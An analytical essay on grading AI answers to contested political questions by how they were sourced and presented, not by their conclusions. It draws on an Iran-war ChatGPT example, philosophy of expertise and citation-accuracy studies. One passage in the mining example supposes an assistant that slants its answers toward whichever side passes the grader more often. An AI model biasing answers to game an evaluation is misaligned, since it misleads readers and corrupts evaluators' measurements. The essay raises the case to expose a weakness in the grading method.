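# Judging AI answers on contested topics by process rather than conclusions

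## The problem of grading an answer when people dispute what is right

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about wars, elections, taxes and abortion, and companies, governments and researchers want a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They can easily check a sum or the name of a capital city against the right answer. But political and moral questions often have no right answer that everybody accepts, so people would dispute the answer key too. An alternative, familiar from newsrooms and intelligence agencies, is to judge how the assistant made and presented the answer. Graders can check whether a reader can trace the claims, what sort of sources they come from, whether the information is current, and whether the answer keeps facts apart from opinions.

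A small test from March 2026 shows how judging an answer's process can differ from judging its conclusion. Within days of the start of the bombing on February 28, Forum AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT "Why did the US and Israel bomb Iran?" The answer relied entirely on reporting by Al Jazeera, a news network funded by the state of Qatar. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, criticizes the answer for making broad claims based on one outlet, but he does not claim that it was wrong.

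A grader who marks an answer by its conclusion must first decide why the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American and Israeli officials called the strikes preemptive self-defense against Iran's nuclear and missile programs. Critics called them a war of choice, and some suspected President Trump of wanting a distraction from troubles at home. The administration's own account also shifted. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American bases, while Trump said he might have forced Israel's hand. A grader who believes the officials and a grader who believes the critics will give the same answer opposite marks, and neither has any reason to check how the AI reached it.

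A grader who judges process starts with the citations and finds that they all lead to one outlet. The grader then checks whether the cited articles contain what the answer claims and when they were published. The dates matter because Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran in June 2025, so an answer about the wrong campaign could look plausible. The answer loses marks for relying on a single outlet even if everything in it is true. The approach is attractive because two people who disagree bitterly about the war could still agree on that mark.

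### From question to citation

An assistant with web search builds its answer in steps, and any test of process has to examine one or more of them. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page for users, sets out the main ones:

1. The user asks a question, and ChatGPT either answers from what it learned in training or searches the web for current information.
2. For a search, ChatGPT typically rewrites the question as one or more queries. It may draw on the user's rough location, or on details it has saved from earlier conversations.
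3. The search returns a pool of candidate pages. OpenAI says only that the ranking uses "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information."
4. The model picks some of those pages and writes an answer from them, sometimes after a second or third round of searching.
5. ChatGPT attaches citations, which the reader can open.

OpenAI warns on the same page that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises readers to check that a cited source supports the answer.

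Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data behind real ChatGPT sessions and found that most of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not cited in its answers. They put 80 questions to the GPT-5.5 Instant setting, 20 times each. An average run issued one or two queries, retrieved about 23 main candidate pages and cited six or seven. A slower "thinking" setting of GPT-5.4, which they tried on fewer questions, issued about 12 queries, retrieved more than 70 pages and cited about eight.

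The step in which the model rewrites the user's question as search queries deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. None of the GPT-5.5 runs searched for the user's exact words, and about 70 percent of the runs with a Chinese question searched only in English. This presumably excludes much of the Chinese-language press before the model chooses any sources.

The Iran answer could have gone wrong at more than one step. The search may have returned little except Al Jazeera, or it may have returned twenty outlets and the model used only one. The answer would look the same in both cases, but the fix would be different. Chance may also have played a part. When Jiang and colleagues ran a question 20 times, nearly 45 percent of the candidate pages appeared in only one run. Two runs had in common only about 29 percent of the pages they found between them, and about 40 percent of the websites.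 Hall does not give the text of the Iran answer or say how many times Forum AI asked the question. His example shows that ChatGPT can produce a single-outlet answer on a major war, but not how often it does.

### Facts, values and words

A contested topic is a question on which large groups of informed people disagree about the facts, the values or both. Under a conclusion standard, a grader compares an answer's conclusion with one that somebody considers correct or neutral. Under a process standard, a grader assesses how an assistant made and presented the answer, without first having to decide whether the conclusion is right. A content judgment is a decision about what is true, important or acceptable on the disputed matter.

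By definition, a process standard should require no judgment about the content of the dispute, but applying one can require it, as Hall's own complaint shows. He objects to claims that rest on "a single news source from one perspective." Anyone can count the sources, but saying that Al Jazeera offers one perspective means judging its coverage of the Middle East, which is very close to the dispute about the war. Forum AI's staff and advisers have openly made a related judgment. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as independent.

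Outside the research literature, critics mix objections to a chatbot's sources with objections to its conclusions. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, suggested that chatbots' reliance on outlets like Al Jazeera may explain their answers on whether Israel has committed genocide in Gaza, and complained that ChatGPT found genocide likely. A reader who agreed with ChatGPT's conclusion would not think it needed explaining.

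It also helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Evidence could in principle settle whether Iran was about to attack American forces, although much of that evidence is secret. No document will settle whether a country may start a war to remove a threat that is years away, because that is a question of value.

Other disagreements are about the meaning of a word. Rubio spoke of an "imminent threat" to American bases if Israel struck Iran. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed, said there was no evidence that Iran was going to strike the United States first. Both statements can be true. The two men could agree on every event and still disagree about whether a threat that depends on an ally's attack counts as imminent.

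*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions of value, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", from questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. It studies neutrality only on questions of value. Disputes about words are easier to miss. Wilde and colleagues describe a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts who checked such claims could reasonably disagree about this one because they differed over how much support "most" requires.

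Grading an answer by its conclusion works well enough for a settled fact, such as the date of the first strikes. On a question of value, it rewards agreement with the grader. When the dispute is about what a word means, the grader can mark a statement false just because its author used a looser definition.

### The missing answer key

Some researchers have tried to get around the lack of an answer key by using questionnaires. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people." Respondents choose one of four options for each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," with no neutral choice. A formula turns the answers into a point on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers give the test to a language model and treat the point's distance from the center as a measure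 of bias.

A model's position on the Political Compass test varies considerably with how the test is given. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models and found that ten had pushed the models into picking an option. Without that push, neither of the GPT-4 versions they tried picked one for any statement. Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 landed at (−1.5, −1.9) when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements and at (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt asked it to "state" its opinion. That difference is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's map for 2020.

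Those models are long obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight newer open models in 14 languages and found that the results still shifted with the instructions, the language and the answer format. They also worked out the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the scores. Random guessing averages out at the exact center of the map. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree," scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which makes it look distinctly authoritarian even though its answers don't depend on the statements. So a score near the center may reflect either moderate answers or incoherent ones.

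Careful measurement can fix some of this. Debevc and colleagues averaged over 300 variations of the prompt for each version of a model, which gives a far steadier position than running the test once. But averaging gives no reason to think that the center is the right place to be. The test has hardly changed since 2001, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that (0,0) matches the average opinion of the public today, which differs from one society to the next. Even a perfect match would not show that the center is right. Stray and colleagues point out that the studies in this tradition do not argue that either the zero point or the spread of human opinion is neutral. On a question of fact, for example, the midpoint between "Iran was about to attack" and "Iran was no threat" is a third claim about Iran, and we have no more reason to believe it than the other two.

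Compass tests also don't measure the quality of a model's sources, so a model can score well and still routinely cite unreliable ones, as Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. AI companies have noticed some of these limits. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rejects multiple-choice tests as too narrow and describes a replacement that uses about 500 open-ended questions to look for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions that the model presents as its own. This is much closer to a test of process, but OpenAI excluded web search because, it said, separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources. An answer drawn wholly from Al Jazeera could therefore have passed without anyone noticing its source.

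### Hall's case for judging process

Hall's essay states the argument in its bluntest form. Nobody can find out whether an AI system gives accurate, unbiased analysis of a contested event by "checking if it takes the side of the issue you like," because that "confuses partisanship for truth." He would have evaluators ask whether the system represents what is known, conveys what is uncertain and presents the strongest versions of the competing interpretations. His account of a good answer comes to roughly this:

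- It admits ignorance where the system does not know.
- It expresses as much confidence as the evidence warrants, and no more.
- On a genuinely contested issue it gives each side's main claims fairly and in their strongest form.
- It does not refuse to engage with one side more than the other.
- It is as up to date on one side as on the other.
- Where the evidence points overwhelmingly one way, it comes down on that side and avoids false balance.

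A grader could check some of this without having an opinion about the war, by counting refusals and comparing the dates of the material on each side. The words "genuinely contested" and "overwhelmingly" are harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether an issue is open or closed before knowing whether the answer should present both sides or pick one. That decision is a judgment about content, and much depends on it, though the list presents it only as a condition. The list also oddly omits sources, although the essay's leading example of failure is an answer with only one source.

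Hall has a stake in the matter because he advises Forum AI and co-wrote both of its papers on the method. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI*, the company sells evaluations of AI systems for a monthly fee, has a network of more than 500 experts, and has raised $3 million, part of it from the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI search company. The essay argues that AI companies lack the expertise to judge political answers and have biases of their own. It also argues that government may set ground rules (Hall calls the US federal guidance on unbiased AI "a reasonable start") but should not rule on particular answers. That leaves the job to an independent evaluator, the role Forum AI offers to fill.

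None of this refutes the argument, which readers can assess without trusting Hall. But it matters for the Iran test, where the only evidence is Forum AI's own account, and for the claim that experts can supply the missing standard. On that claim, Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel of equally qualified people might have set different targets.

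Four process standards apply most directly to an answer like the one about Iran. Two of them, provenance and sourcing transparency, go together. Provenance is the chain from a claim back to whoever first made or recorded it. Sourcing transparency is whether the answer shows its sources so that a reader can find and check them. The Iran answer may have done rather well by that test, since Forum AI could see at once where everything came from. The answer ran into trouble on source quality, which is how reliable a source is held to be based on its type, record or independence.

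Timeliness is whether an answer reflects what was known on the day the assistant gave it. This is hard in the first week of a war, when officials keep changing their explanation. Fact-opinion separation is whether the answer separates checkable facts from opinions and says whose opinions they are. "Iran posed an imminent threat" fails this standard because it doesn't say whose view it is, while "Rubio said that Iran posed an imminent threat" meets it even if Rubio was mistaken.

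## The argument for process standards, premise by premise

An answer can earn a good mark for attributing the "imminent threat" to Rubio, but someone who wants to know whether an assistant is reliable may wonder why the mark matters. To get from good process to reliability, defenders of process standards need four premises:

1. Evaluators disagree about the right conclusions on contested topics.
2. They agree, or could agree, about what good process is.
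3. They can check the process without settling the conclusion.
4. Good process makes true answers more likely.

Therefore, process standards can grade the reliability of AI answers fairly, even where evaluators disagree about the conclusion.

The argument fails for a different reason depending on which premise is false. If evaluators already agree on the conclusion, they don't need process standards. If they can't agree on what good process is, a dispute about Iran becomes a dispute about whether Al Jazeera is a reliable source. If they can't check the process without taking a view of the conclusion, they are still judging the conclusion. And if good process doesn't make true answers more likely, graders are rewarding neat footnotes, which have some value because readers can follow them but don't show that an answer is reliable.

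Surveys can test whether people agree about good process, and accuracy studies can test whether good process leads to truth. The question of whether anyone can judge the process without judging the conclusion is partly philosophical, and philosophers have worked on an older version of it.

### Choosing between experts without being one

A juror who hears two engineers disagree about why a bridge fell down can't redo the engineering. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice like this, who has no usable opinions on the subject, can still have good reason to trust one expert over a rival. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

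- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded them
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' past track records

A novice can collect much of this without an opinion on the disputed question, which is what premise 3 requires. Interests are often the easiest to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. A reader who knows nothing about oncology can use that. Knowing about interests helps less when everybody has a stake, which is certainly the usual situation in a war. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what we should do if all the experts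 may be biased, or if we don't know which ones are, and suspects that this is our usual situation.

Counting the experts on each side is trickier than it looks, and Goldman's treatment of it bears directly on answers that cite several outlets. Suppose that a newspaper publishes a certain kind of claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. Seeing the claim in that newspaper should multiply a reader's odds that it is true by 80/20, or 4. A reader who started at even odds is now 80 percent confident. If a second newspaper with the same record investigates independently and publishes the claim too, the odds go up by another factor of 4, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But suppose that the second newspaper just reprints the first. What matters now is this ratio:

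P(second publishes, given that the first did and the claim is true) ÷ P(second publishes, given that the first did and the claim is false)

For a newspaper that reprints everything, the ratio is 1/1, and the reader should stay at 80 percent. Goldman points out that the copying need not be total. A newspaper that reprints 40 percent of the first one's stories also adds no evidence if it is as likely to reprint false stories as true ones.

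So an answer about Iran that cited five outlets instead of one would be no better supported if all five had rewritten the same Al Jazeera report. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's formula does allow copying to add support in some cases. An editor who throws out the less plausible wire stories is more likely to reprint true stories than false ones, which raises the ratio above 1. A grader who only counts citations will miss both whether the outlets copied the same report and whether they checked its plausibility first.

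Goldman also accepts that a novice can learn something from how an expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess the rebuttals. Goldman treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign of knowledge, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Such replies from a chatbot are almost no evidence of knowledge. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, observes that people who write like physicists usually know some physics, whereas a chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not the content is right. This is a good reason for graders to check an answer's sources rather than rely on its prose.

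In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) turns this reasoning into a checklist for citizens with a high school education and web access. They first judge whether scientists have the relevant expertise, are honest, and answer the evidence and arguments that other researchers raise against them. Then they look for a consensus among the scientists who pass. The signs of dishonesty include taking quotations out of context and repeatedly citing research that doesn't support the claim, and a grader can check an AI answer for both.

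Anderson's best example for premise 3 is an imaginary exchange about evolution. A denialist asserts that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist replies with a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern toothed whales. The denialist repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this is no reply. If the denialist had instead objected, wrongly, that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, the objection would have had the form of a reply, and Anderson says that the listener could not then fault the denialist on this ground. The test therefore detects people who ignore their critics but not people who answer them with falsehoods.

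Another item on the checklist requires judging content as well as form. Anderson counts it against scientists if they promote "crackpot theories" in other fields, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. Someone applying the checklist therefore has to decide which theories are crackpot. Anderson reduces this problem by counting only theories that the public generally knows to be baseless. That restriction works where the public agrees, so it is least useful on contested topics.

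The checklist also works best on questions that scientists have studied for years. Anderson applies it to climate change, where a citizen can find a survey of the research literature in which 75 percent of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming and none rejected it. No such survey was possible for the Iran war in its first week. Where experts have reached no consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment, and an AI answer could reasonably give the same advice. Anderson also admits that many Americans who could apply the criteria to climate change don't. That is a problem for premise 2, since people may be able to agree on a standard but not use it when they dislike the answer it gives.

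### Cakes, trials and bets

Even a process that everyone accepts may produce a false answer. How much that matters depends on what the process is for. In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguishes three possibilities.

In perfect procedural justice, we have an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to reach it. If a cake should be shared equally, one person can cut it and take the last piece, and that person will cut equal slices to avoid getting a small one. In imperfect procedural justice, we have an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict defendants if and only if they committed the crime, and a court that follows every rule will still sometimes get this wrong. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, the final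 distribution of the money is fair, whatever it is, because fair bets led to it.

AI evaluation on factual questions differs from the bets because following the right steps doesn't make an answer right. Either Iran was about to attack American forces or it wasn't, and careful sourcing can't change which. Since a true answer exists apart from the procedure, the evaluation can't be pure in Rawls's sense. It isn't perfect either, because careful people with good sources sometimes reach false conclusions. At best, then, it resembles Rawls's trial, whose rules people designed to find the truth and can reasonably expect to succeed most of the time. Process standards deserve that comparison only if premise 4 is true.

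Graders who judge answers by process will make the same two kinds of mistake as courts. They will pass some false answers that are well sourced, as courts acquit some guilty defendants, and fail some true answers that are poorly sourced, as courts convict some innocent ones. Rawls notes that such miscarriages of justice can happen through no human fault. A grade therefore can't establish whether an answer is true.

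Questions of value are less clear. People who think there is no fact about whether a country may start a war over a distant threat might accept a fair hearing of both sides as pure procedure, but people who believe in moral truths will say that even a fair hearing can reach the wrong conclusion. Rawls adds that in the pure case, people must actually carry out the procedure; it isn't enough that a fair procedure could have led to the same result. An assistant that writes its answer from memory and then searches for pages to cite may produce the same text as one that read the pages first, so a grader who sees only the text can't tell which of them weighed both sides.

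### Checking the process against the truth

The comparison with trials raises the objection that evaluators can't check whether a process standard picks out reliable answers on contested topics. Reliability, as Magnus notes, commonly means the share of a process's outputs that are true, so someone would have to count how many of the answers that pass are true. Evaluators can't agree on which answers are true, which is why they need a process standard.

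Graders could treat their own beliefs as the correct answers. Goldman describes scientists doing something like this when they judge colleagues by how often their opinions match, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. This may be reasonable for scientists, but a grader who does it with answers about the Iran war is again rewarding agreement with the grader's own views.

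A less obvious mistake is to check a method by using the same method. Lynch and Silva (2016), following the philosopher William Alston, call this epistemic circularity in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* They discuss the example of the senses. I can list many occasions when my senses were right and conclude that they are reliable, but I know they were right only because I trusted them. Graders can easily make this mistake. If they test a rule that favors official sources by looking up the facts in official sources, the rule will score very well even if those sources are wrong.

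The usual reply is to test the process standard on settled questions and extend the result to disputed ones. Goldman illustrates the reasoning with an eclipse. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees a forecaster get many such predictions right can conclude that the forecaster knows something, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, graders could score the process behind thousands of answers to questions with known answers. If 95 percent of the answers that pass are true, compared with only 70 percent of those that fail, the graders have some reason to trust the standard on disputed questions.

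The reply assumes that good process is linked to truth on disputed questions in much the same way as on settled ones. To say that passing answers about Iran are 95 percent reliable, graders must assume that the rate measured on settled questions also holds on disputed ones. They can rank one assistant above another on the weaker assumption that passing answers are still true more often than failing ones.

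Even the weaker assumption can fail, because settled questions are not a random sample. Many are settled because the records are good and nobody gains by lying about them. A government that gives the correct length of its bridges may still mislead people about why it went to war. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British officials said that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, and leading newspapers carried the claims. Inspectors later found no such stockpiles. An answer written in early 2003 could have cited highly rated sources, attributed every statement and been up to date, yet still misled its readers.

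Questions that were once disputed but have since been settled make a better test than questions nobody ever disputed. Graders could score answers during a dispute and compare the scores with the truth once it is known. Criminal courts have had a similar check since DNA testing began to expose old wrongful convictions. But DNA can clear people only where investigators kept biological evidence, and delayed grading works only for disputes that evidence eventually settles, which excludes pure questions of value.

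Magnus also points out that a chatbot's accuracy depends on the version, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and that developers may change the chatbot at any time. A measured rate of true answers can be out of date within weeks. This is a reason to calibrate the standard across many assistants instead of certifying a single assistant once.

### When the sides disagree about evidence

Calibration requires both sides to accept the same facts as settled, and some disputes are too deep for that. The philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, starts with an easy case. Two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew hit more triples last year than George Brett, and they settle the argument by checking the record book. Fogelin calls such an exchange normal because the two people share many beliefs and preferences, as well as a procedure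 for resolving their disagreement.

In a deep disagreement, the two sides clash over principles that an argument normally takes for granted. Both may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous. Fogelin holds that argument can't resolve such a dispute, because the two sides lack the common ground that argument needs. One of Fogelin's examples is abortion, where people can agree about when the heartbeat begins and when the fetus becomes viable and still disagree about its moral status. Another is affirmative action quotas, where one side holds that only individuals can have moral claims and the other holds that groups can have them too.

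These examples are a weaker objection to process standards than they might seem. The two sides in Fogelin's quota dispute can agree on all the history and statistics. They could therefore agree on whether an AI answer cites the statistics correctly and attributes each moral view to the people who hold it, even if they never agree about quotas. Process standards are harder to defend when people disagree about what counts as evidence.

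Lynch (2009) focuses on such disputes in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*. The two sides share a goal, such as finding out the truth about the past, but use different basic methods. Each can defend its method only by relying on it, and they share no higher principle that could decide between them. Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, gives the usual example: one person holds that the fossil and historical record is the most reliable guide to the distant past, and the other that a holy book is. Lynch and Silva explain why neither can persuade the other. Defending a basic principle to a challenger requires a reason that the challenger could recognize as one. The only arguments for a basic principle are circular, so they provide no such reason.

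It doesn't follow that both methods are equally good. A geologist may be fully justified in trusting the fossil record, and right about the age of the Earth, without being able to persuade a creationist. Similarly, a process rule can be accurate and still fail premise 2.

*Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, suggests two signs of a deep disagreement. It has a ripple effect, so one dispute stands in for many others, and it is fundamental, so the two sides soon disagree about which methods and institutions to trust. They give different weight to scripture, personal testimony and official statistics.

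Suppose a creationist and a geologist disagree about the age of the Earth. A grader who ranks geology journals above Genesis has taken a side, and a grader who ranks them equally has taken a position that the geologist will reject. But if the user asks what Genesis says about the creation, the creationist and the geologist would both want the answer to cite Genesis. The difficulty of ranking sources neutrally therefore comes from the question as much as from the type of source.

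**Personal testimony.** Most disputes about witnesses are shallow, because both sides agree on what would make an account better or worse, though they may disagree about how much weight it deserves against a written record. Goldman notes that a juror can check whether an eyewitness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is, and both sides accept such checks. The dispute gets deeper when the testimony concerns something outsiders can't observe, such as a religious experience. Anderson adds that laypeople often have knowledge from their own situation that bears on scientific questions, and a rule that scores all testimony low would discard that knowledge.

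**Official statistics** are the closest thing in politics to Fogelin's record book. Fogelin says that someone who raised general doubts about baseball records would seem too bizarre to answer. Doubts about a government's casualty figures are often sensible, since the government may have a reason to distort them. But people who distrust the figures usually point to other evidence, such as hospital records, household surveys or satellite images, and the government's defenders can examine the same evidence. The two sides share most of their methods, even though they distrust different institutions. The disagreement becomes deep only if one side dismisses every possible check as part of the same deception.

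So the objection defeats a single ranking of sources for some questions about religion and origins, but it is much weaker when applied to everyday political disputes. Fogelin doesn't think deep disagreements have to be common and warns against confusing them with heated ones. Ranalli adds that a deep disagreement may last a long time and still be resolvable.

Lynch's solution borrows from Rawls. *After the Spade Turns* (2016) examines "epistemic contractarianism," roughly the idea that people could justify shared methods of inquiry by what they would agree to under fair conditions, even when they have no further reasons for those methods. *An agonistic response to deep disagreement* (Lagewaard, 2021) criticizes Lynch's version, the Method Game, and proposes treating lasting conflict as something to live with. Evaluators could borrow a modest part of Lynch's idea by fixing their standards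 before they see which answers pass. That would stop people from choosing rules to suit a result, but it would not persuade someone already certain that scripture outranks geology.

### Neutral in wording, in justification and in effect

People who call a standard neutral can mean different things. The rule "prefer outlets that no government controls" is neutral in wording because it mentions neither side of any dispute. It is neutral in justification if people can accept the reason for it whatever they think about the dispute. The reason here is that governments have an interest in what their outlets report, and both supporters and critics of the Iran war could accept that. The rule is neutral in effect if true answers have the same chance of passing whichever side they favor. It may well fail this test in a war where one side's account reaches the world mainly through state broadcasters.

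Neutral wording is easy to achieve and proves little. Premises 2 and 3 are about justification, that is, what evaluators can agree on and check without taking sides. The argument has a gap because none of the four premises covers effect, so all four can be true while the grades favor one side.

In an invented example, graders collect AI answers about whether various mines have polluted nearby rivers. Some answers favor the mining companies (side A) and some favor the residents (side B). Evidence for the companies tends to come from government monitoring data and published studies, which score high on source quality. Evidence for the residents tends to come from personal testimony, local radio and photographs, which score low. The graders have 100 true and 100 false answers for each side. True answers pass the source test 90 percent of the time when they favor A and 60 percent when they favor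 B, while false answers pass 20 percent of the time on both sides.

| | Favoring A | Favoring B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers that pass | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False answers that pass | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of passing answers that are true | 82% | 75% |
| Share of failing answers that are true | 11% | 33% |

Premise 4 holds, because 79 percent of the passing answers across both sides are true, compared with 24 percent of the failing ones. The residents might agree that monitoring data is generally better evidence than local radio. But true answers in their favor fail four times as often as true answers in the companies' favor, and someone who reads only passing answers will see three true ones that help the companies for every two that help the residents.

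The gap also gives an AI company a reason to build a biased assistant. Suppose exactly one side is right about each mine and the assistant's only aim is to pass. When it thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right, an answer for the mining company has a 55 percent chance of passing and an answer for the residents only 40 percent. The assistant does better by siding with the company unless it is at least 64 percent sure that the residents are right.

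Graders could relax the source test until 90 percent of the true answers for B pass, but more false ones would pass too. If the pass rate for B's false answers rose from 20 to 50 percent, only 64 percent of B's passing answers would be true, and readers would have good reason to trust them less. Reporting why an answer failed would help without letting more false answers pass. Weak sources and sources that contradict the claim are very different problems, but both get the same failing grade.

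The graders would also have trouble noticing the problem. They see only that 55 percent of the answers for A pass and 40 percent of those for B. A perfectly even-handed test, one that passed 90 percent of true answers and 20 percent of false ones on both sides, would give the same figures if half of the answers for A were true and only 29 percent of those for B. To tell the two situations apart, the graders have to know which answers are true. They could find out for mines where later testing of the water settled the question, but they would still need to work out the pass rates for each side separately, because an overall accuracy figure would look fine in either case.

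## Provenance and sourcing transparency: can the reader trace the claim?

Tracing a claim to its source requires less knowledge of the truth than any other check on process. Someone who has no idea whether a mine polluted a river can still open a link and see whether the page mentions the river. But people who call an answer "well sourced" may mean several different things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

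1. Does the answer give a source for the claim?
2. Does the link work?
3. Does the page support the claim?
4. Does the page lead back to whoever first made or recorded the claim?
5. Did the source shape the answer?

An outsider with web access and enough time can usually check everything on this list except whether the source shaped the answer. That depends on how the assistant produced the answer, which the finished text doesn't show.

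Few readers do even the easy checks. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026). So checking falls mostly to professional graders in practice, and they need a way to score sourcing.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually score citation support with two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both for AI search tools. They took the underlying idea of verifiability from Wikipedia, which requires editors to back up statements with sources.

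To check whether the cited pages support a statement, the grader puts "according to the cited pages" in front of it and asks whether an ordinary reader would accept the result. The statement doesn't have to be true, so a page with the claim that the moon is made of cheese supports an answer with the same claim.

Suppose an assistant writes five sentences about the Iran war, with six citations. The answer and its sources are invented.

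| Sentence in the answer | Citations | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The bombing began on February 28. | Two, and both give the date | Yes |
| Rubio argued that Israel was going to attack anyway. | One, a transcript of his remarks | Yes |
| Most Americans opposed the bombing. | One, a poll about the June 2025 strikes | No |
| Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran in 2025. | Two, one about each country's strikes | Yes, together |
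| Iran was close to building a nuclear weapon. | None | No |

Five of the six citations support their sentence, so precision is 5/6, or 83 percent. Three of the five sentences are fully supported, so recall is 3/5, or 60 percent. Both citations for the 2025 strikes count toward precision, although neither covers the whole sentence, because Liu and colleagues didn't want to penalize an assistant for combining sources. Graders who want a single figure can take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × 0.83 × 0.60 ÷ (0.83 + 0.60), or about 70 percent.

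Graders need to measure both recall and precision because an assistant can easily raise one while the other stays low. An assistant that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. A single correct citation in an otherwise uncited answer would give perfect precision but recall close to zero.

Even together, the numbers leave out a lot. They weight every sentence equally, but the one unsourced sentence in this answer is about the nuclear weapon, which is what people are arguing about. The assistant could also raise its precision to 100 percent by deleting the link to the wrong poll, but the reader would be no better informed. Neither number depends on how many outlets the answer uses, so the ChatGPT answer that relied entirely on Al Jazeera could have scored 100 percent on both.

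In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people grade Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and found an average citation recall of 51.5 percent and an average citation precision of 74.5 percent. Those products are now outdated, but the figures are still the usual baseline.

### How recent assistants do

Broken links are the easiest fault to find and probably the easiest to fix. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 5 and 18 percent of the links failed. To separate dead pages from invented ones, they looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They found no archived copy for 3 to 13 percent of all links, which suggests that the models invented most of those addresses.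 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent performed worst and also produced the most links, about 113 per question.

Rao and colleagues then gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small link-checking program and let them correct their own answers. The share of failed links fell from 16 percent to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 percent for the other two. So an assistant that still gives readers invented links is skipping a check that takes little effort.

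Whether the sources support the claims is a harder problem. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of what each assistant had searched for and found. They also put 1,000 of the users' prompts to 2026 models from the same four companies. They split the answers into single claims and had an AI judge look for support, first in the citation right after the claim, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited.

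The nearest citation supported only 30 to 46 percent of the claims, depending on the assistant. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent were supported only by pages the reader never saw. The judge found no support anywhere for about 15 to 20 percent. Invented links had become rare, at 1 to 2 percent. The claims came from everyday conversations about things like travel and health, so the figures don't measure how assistants do on contested topics specifically.

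*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) reports much better scores on disputed claims. The researchers collected 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to the assistants in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who already believed it. An AI judge then compared the factual statements in each answer with the pages the assistant had cited. It found support for 86 percent of Perplexity's statements, 85 percent of GPT-5's, 83 percent of GPT-4o's and 74 percent of Qwen Chat's.

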